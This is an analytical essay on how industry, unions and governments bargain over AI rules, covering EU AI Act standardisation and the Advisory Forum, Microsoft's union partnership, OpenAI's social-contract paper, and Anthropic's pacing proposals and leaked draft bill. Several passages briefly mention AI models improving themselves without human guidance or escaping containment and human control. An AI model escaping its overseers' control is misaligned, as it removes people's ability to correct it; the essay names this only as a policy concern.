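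Taking part also requires money and time. Experts usually pay for their own travel, and one from a non-profit group waited nine months for access to documents. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC called gathering her side's comments while attending meetings "a full-time job". The Commission replies that EU grants cover most of the four organisations' costs. ETUC's operating grant averages €366,000 a year, but it has to cover work on all standards, not only AI. Some ISO and IEC committees have also refused to admit ETUC and Small Business Standards, although more than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO and IEC texts.

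Labour is thus represented in a fairly corporatist way, through one recognised peak association of unions. Companies choose their own experts and attend directly, without needing an employers' federation to reconcile their demands first. A large company therefore has more freedom than Schmitter's model would allow.

### How much the Commission controls

Defenders of industry's role usually argue that turning legal duties into workable tests requires engineers who know the systems. The Commission adds that private companies are the main users of the standards. It also rejects the conflict-of-interest rules that it applies to its own expert groups, because they would exclude every company that supplies AI. This is a good argument for letting companies take part but a weak one for secrecy, because disclosing who pays an engineer does not make the engineer's knowledge less useful.

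Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux* (2026), make a stronger case that the EU has kept some of its power. Its hard controls include legal recognition, which it could withdraw, and a 2022 law that reserves decisions on requested standards for the national bodies. The Commission had complained that some multinationals held too many votes, especially in ETSI, the third recognised organisation. Its softer controls include funding, negotiating the terms of a request, and sending officials to meetings. Seven officials now follow JTC 21 as observers.

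The quality management standard shows these controls working. Large technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt an existing global standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. The Commission judged it unsuitable, partly because of how it treats risk, and JTC 21 wrote a different text, although the same employee edited that too. The resulting standard, EN 18286, gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The companies did not fully capture the process, but they may have won smaller concessions in the wording.

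Once CEN and CENELEC accept a request from the Commission, it has no formal right to change a standard's technical content, though it can refuse to endorse the result. Hennessy and Mügge warn that if the Commission uses its controls heavily, it could damage trust in European standards generally. Their evidence includes ten off-the-record interviews, but they could not establish how officials behave in working groups.

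Outsiders have less leverage. ETUC has two of the three powers Ayres and Braithwaite describe, since it sees the drafts and has a seat, but it cannot bring an enforcement case itself. Once the Commission has endorsed a standard, only member states and the European Parliament can lodge the formal objection that may lead to its withdrawal. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see finished harmonised standards, which carry the presumption of conformity. The Commission maintains that the ruling does not cover minutes or working papers.

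The Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about this secrecy in July 2025. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), published on 25 November, found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. The Observatory was therefore right that the process is opaque, but the decision does not support a claim that nobody in government checks it.

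### The Advisory Forum

The AI Act also created an Advisory Forum to involve outside groups in its implementation. The Act's preamble says that the members should include the social partners, meaning recognised employers' and workers' organisations, but the binding article reserves no seats for them. It mentions industry, start-ups, small firms, civil society and academia. Future of Life Institute's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) lists five permanent members, including the three recognised standards organisations, which, unlike unions, therefore have guaranteed seats on a body that advises on standards.

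The forum started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and seven months later civil society groups wrote to the Commission to complain that they had not heard the outcome (Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* (2026)). On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed 174 members, who first met on 19 June. In July, ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) reported that the forum still had no co-chairs or rules of procedure. ECNL, a non-profit law group with its own seat, counted only 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit, about a fifth of the forum. That count may include trade associations, which can also be non-profit.

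The forum can influence standards mainly through the Commission's duty to consult it on new requests, but the Commission issued both of its AI requests before the forum existed. A July 2026 amendment to the Act requires another request, for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together, which will be a better test of whether the Commission listens to the forum. The Commission selected the forum's 174 members, and the forum can only advise and cannot commit any of them to a deal, so it is closer to pluralist consultation than to concertation.

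### Late standards and a postponed law

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force six days before that date and postponed them. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says some deadlines were extended by up to two years. The new law's preamble, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the late standards and national governments' slow preparations as reasons for the delay.

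Much of the technical work remains. According to Portail Qualité, JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), the first part of a standard on AI trustworthiness, covers how systems keep logs. It reached enquiry in May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date.

Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of slowing the work on purpose. The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 did delay the quality management standard by more than a year, but both sides contributed to the delay, since rejecting the companies' preferred text also took time. Companies could benefit from the delay even if they had not planned it.

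The postponement shows that the weakest part of this private interest government is the state's threat to step in. When the standards ran late, the Commission could have prepared common specifications. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance. The EU then gave companies more time, so the delay brought them relief instead of stricter rules from the state. The Commission could make its threat more credible by drafting a specification for risk management now and adopting it if the standard is late again, even though this would duplicate some of JTC 21's work.

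## The United States: bargains proposed by AI companies

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so American AI companies have been able to propose their own terms for dealing with government and workers. Microsoft formed a partnership with unions in 2023. In 2026 OpenAI published a plan for sharing the gains from AI, and Anthropic's chief executive outlined a law for frontier labs, including Anthropic.

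### Microsoft and the AFL-CIO

In December 2023 Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, announced a partnership to share information about AI with workers and their representatives, bring workers' opinions and expertise into the design of AI systems, and propose public policies on skills. Microsoft would run learning sessions, host labour summits and supply online material for union leaders.

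Philip Freeman, a trainee at the European Trade Union Institute, called the partnership between the AFL-CIO and Microsoft a significant step but asked what would happen if Microsoft changed its attitude to unions. He wrote in Social Europe's *AFL-CIO/Microsoft AI partnership* that the two sides had published little beyond a press release, and that the deal seemed to be neither a collective agreement nor any other binding contract, so it rested on the company's goodwill. The AFL-CIO had no obvious way to check the quality of the information Microsoft gave it, or to make the company act on workers' comments. Freeman advised unions to build their own technical expertise.

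Training has been the most visible result of this kind of cooperation. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, an AFL-CIO member, announced an academy to train teachers in AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's 2026 agreement with the ACTU also relies on learning sessions. Some of Microsoft's own unionised staff got firmer terms. In the same month as the AFL-CIO partnership, testers at its game company ZeniMax negotiated a clause that requires management to notify their union when AI may affect their work, and to bargain over the effects if the union asks. The testers already had a recognised union and were negotiating a contract, which gave them bargaining power that the federation lacked.

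### OpenAI's social contract

OpenAI made a much broader proposal on 6 April 2026, in a 13-page paper. The announcement, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), presents the ideas as "early and exploratory", for others to refine or choose among through the democratic process. The company compares the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest people, with the industrial changes that led to the New Deal of the 1930s. It wants governments to consider:

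- higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and perhaps taxes related to automated labour
- a public wealth fund that gives every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings
- a safety net that expands automatically when job losses pass a set threshold, and benefits that follow people from job to job
- credits, subsidies or public equity stakes to finance the energy supply that AI needs
- access to AI as a basic service, like literacy or electricity.

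OpenAI's own contribution is small. It offered research grants of up to $100,000, up to $1 million in credits for its models, and discussions at a new workshop in Washington. By 9 June, it had received more than 400 responses, closed the inbox and begun reviewing grant candidates.

Workers would get a "formal way to collaborate with management" on how AI affects job quality, safety and labour rights. OpenAI also suggests that employers and unions try a 32-hour week at full pay, as long as output holds steady. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a hostile passage-by-passage commentary on the paper, points out that this suggestion contains the only mention of unions and that the paper never mentions collective bargaining. It also objects that the wealth fund has no source of money. Norway taxes oil at about 78 per cent to fill its fund, whereas OpenAI says only that policymakers and AI companies should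 work out together how to "seed" one.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a more specific proposal elsewhere. According to Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, he has suggested that companies above a certain valuation give the fund 2.5 per cent of their market value in shares each year, which would be $25 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. Both this and higher corporate taxes would be real concessions, but OpenAI's paper commits the company to neither. The energy subsidies, however, would help it directly.

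Kevin Callinan of the Irish union Fórsa thinks many of the proposals deserve serious engagement. But in *Big Tech is writing a New Deal, so where is our government?*, he argues that OpenAI is asking society to reorganise itself around the speed at which the company plans to deploy AI, while lobbying against rules that might slow it down. He suspects that the plan's ambition helps the company, because a wealth fund takes far longer to pass than a safety standard. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports a similar charge from critics who called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Callinan's main complaint is that workers would receive benefits but have no power to negotiate them. Unions in the wage bargains of the 1970s gave up something they could otherwise have taken, whereas OpenAI does not offer to hold back any use of AI and the workers it describes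 have nothing to withhold.

The political scientist Andrew Hall goes further and argues that a social contract of this kind cannot work. In his May 2026 essay "The Politics of Jobless Prosperity", he gives three reasons, which Saunders summarises in *AIPolitics 15*. First, the powerful agree to social contracts only when the people affected by a change force them to. Second, an offer to a group that has not yet organised does not bind anyone. Third, the labs are designing their offers for today's politics, which will have changed by the time a real negotiation starts. Hall expects a populist backlash only once unemployment has risen by about two percentage points and voters blame AI for it.

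Hall's first reason overstates the history. Bismarck's government introduced sickness insurance in Germany in 1883 partly to draw workers away from the socialists, so a settlement can come from above. But that government was responding to an existing movement and had the power to legislate. OpenAI lacks that power, and no organisation yet represents the people its models may displace, so Hall's second reason is the more serious one for the company.

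Hall proposes using the time before a crisis to measure AI's effects on work and to get labs to accept commitments that take effect automatically once disruption passes a set level. OpenAI's proposal for an expanding safety net is similar, but the company names no thresholds and the obligation would fall on government. Saunders adds that the measurements have to reach someone who can use them. Federal evaluations of frontier models currently go to commerce and intelligence officials, not to any body that represents displaced workers.

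Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, is also suspicious of OpenAI's motives, but he finds its paper more visionary than anything American politicians have produced. He wants politicians to turn it into policy that serves the general interest. This is compatible with much of Hall's argument, because a legislature could adopt the wealth fund and the automatic safety net, and set the tax that pays for them, without treating OpenAI as a party to a contract.

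### Anthropic's rules for frontier labs

Safety rules are a different kind of bargain, because the government wants something that only the labs can supply: care in how they build and release their models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation to bring this about. As described there and by VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, it would include:

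- mandatory risk assessments
- independent testing and audits
- outside evaluators who work inside each lab, with access like that of employees
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model to develop the next one
- government authority to block training or releases.

The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants a law because a lab that slows down alone falls behind its rivals.

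Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and that it will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. The delay puts Anthropic at a real disadvantage because, by Amodei's account, American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait he would require by law.

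The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises to binding rules. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. No new law had followed by early December.

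Anthropic had meanwhile been asking lawmakers for something weaker than Amodei's November outline. On 16 October Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, as Hashim (2026) describes it in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, outside evaluators would assess models for catastrophic risk, but they could certify themselves. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, users and the public. The bill does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. It would also override frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and it would never let the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company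 security and on models that escape containment.

Safety advocates attacked the draft, and Anthropic said it would revise it. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said it had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas in legislative form, and that some proposals were too new to include. His reply appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wrote, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued.

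Anthropic may have been moving in this direction anyway. But the public could object in October only because someone leaked the text, which Ayres and Braithwaite's watchdog would have had a right to see. OpenAI also wanted to limit the states. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had found that OpenAI's proposal for frontier regulation specified federal preemption, which stops states from making their own rules, in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors needed to make the regulation work.

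### Rules that are too strict, or too weak

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that compliance imposes fixed costs that large labs can absorb but that would crush the many businesses building small custom models. In a hypothetical case where assessments and audits cost $20 million a year, a lab with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2 per cent of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent.

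VandeHei and Allen also give the opposing view of safety advocates, that small models carry their own risks, especially when anyone can download and modify them. That is a reason to regulate some small models, but it does not answer the point about cost. A better answer is to apply the costly duties only to labs with frontier models, as Amodei's term "frontier AI legislation" suggests. A start-up trying to catch up with the leaders would still face those duties. Slowing every lab can also protect the one in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

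Market liberals make a general version of Sacks's charge. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that laws closing liquor shops on Sundays suited both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in 2023, arguing that safety campaigners supply the moral case for regulation while the executives of large AI companies gain protection from competitors. This can happen even if the two groups dislike each other and do not conspire.

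Anthropic's leaked draft fits that theory poorly. A company that wanted expensive rules to keep rivals out is unlikely to ask for evaluators who certify themselves, and the campaigners who were supposed to be its allies led the attack on the draft. Hashim argues that Anthropic was trying to protect itself from the government after the Trump administration had targeted it. The November outline fits Sacks's case better, since resident evaluators and a wait of two or three months are expensive. Anthropic may want both rules that bind its rivals and protection from officials. Lawmakers can check for each separately by asking whether a clause costs small firms more than the risk justifies, and whether it leaves the regulator too weak to stop a large firm.

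### Corporatism without labour

Amodei's September plan called for evaluators inside the labs and for "democratic governments and industry" to govern the pace of AI together. The November principles build on that plan. Unions are not among the partners, and only the president and companies signed the White House accord.

In 1979 T.J. Pempel and Keiichi Tsunekawa described a similar arrangement in Japan as "corporatism without labor". Business and farming federations worked closely with ministries and the governing party, while unions, organised mostly by company and divided nationally, had little part in making national policy. Labour's exclusion looks similar in American frontier AI policy, but the rest of the comparison is weaker. Japanese big business had a peak association that could settle on a common position, whereas American labs compete for influence with separate proposals, as pluralism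 would predict. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September urged the labs to negotiate a joint framework for slowing down, which third parties could verify. That would bring them closer to acting as an association, though the letter did not propose it as a substitute for government action.

| Bargain | Who has a seat | Who chose them | What binds the parties | Who can contest it |
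|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and AFL-CIO | One company and a union federation | Each side chose its own representatives | Goodwill | Union members, through their own elections |
| OpenAI's paper | OpenAI; others could send comments | OpenAI selects who gets its grants | Nothing | Legislators, who can ignore or rewrite it |
| White House accord | The president and six companies | The White House convened the companies | Voluntary promises | Congress, by passing a law |
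| Amodei's outline | Government, labs and evaluators | A future law would have to settle this | Legal duties, if Congress passes them | States and courts, if the law leaves their powers intact |

Governments brought unions into wage policy because unions could make it fail. A union of nurses or call-centre workers cannot delay the training of a model in the same way, which may explain why nobody has offered one a place in the bargaining. The labs' own employees could delay it, and in July 2026 over 1,300 of them, by the Institute for Progress's later count, signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

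These employees have knowledge of the models and some power over the company, both of which a regulator needs. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its staff protested. Lab employees also disagree with their managers. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely, which Amodei opposes.

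The lab employees who signed the letter are poor substitutes for the workers whom AI affects. Nobody outside the labs elected them, and they have no organisation that could commit them to a deal or hold them to account. Many own shares whose value depends on the technology that threatens other people's jobs. Their letter was about AI research escaping human control, while a clerk facing redundancy may care more about notice and retraining. Lab employees would make good witnesses for a regulator, and a law could protect those who speak up, but clerks and nurses would need their own representatives.

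### How much capture there is

Two studies have tried to map industry's influence on AI policy more widely. In 2024 Kevin Wei and co-authors interviewed 17 experts about how companies might capture AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned industry's influence on academic research, and nine mentioned the control of information. The interviews are a good guide to where to look for capture because they record what well-placed people were worried about at the time, but they don't measure how often companies' attempts succeeded.

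In a 2026 study of 100 news articles, Abeba Birhane and co-authors identified 249 instances of capture and sorted them into 27 mechanisms. The study is a useful catalogue of methods, but journalists do not report a random sample of what companies do. Suppose that companies hold 1,000 meetings with officials and that 50 of them lead to capture. If newspapers cover 40 of those 50 and only 60 of the other 950, then 40 per cent of the 100 articles will describe capture, although it happened in 5 per cent of the meetings. Choosing articles because they concern industry influence would widen the gap.

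A count of instances cannot show that a company changed a law. A researcher would need to compare the text before and after the company intervened, and find out whether officials would have made the same change without the company. Drafts, meeting records and interviews with officials can help. Anthropic's leaked bill is one such draft, though it shows only what the company asked for.

### Private governance

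Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who distrusts centralised AI regulation, proposed another bargain in 2025. Government would license private bodies to set standards for frontier labs and certify the labs that meet them. Labs that chose to join would be protected from certain lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Ball hopes that private bodies would learn faster than a government agency, and that competition between them would produce better standards.

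This resembles the private interest government of the European standards bodies, except that several certifiers would compete where Europe relies on a near-monopoly, and the lab would get legal protection in exchange for joining. Both differences make capture easier. If a lab can pick its certifier, certifiers have a reason to be lenient. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI made the same point about Anthropic's draft bill, predicting that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Ball's answer is government oversight, since officials could withdraw a lax certifier's licence. But the officials would need enough expertise and independence to notice the laxity before an accident revealed it.

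The legal protection is harder to fix. Amodei would still let people sue companies that follow the rules, whereas Ball would shield companies from some lawsuits to persuade them to join. Under Ball's proposal, a person harmed by a misused model might be unable to sue the lab, and a court case is one of the few ways outsiders can find out whether the certifier did its job.
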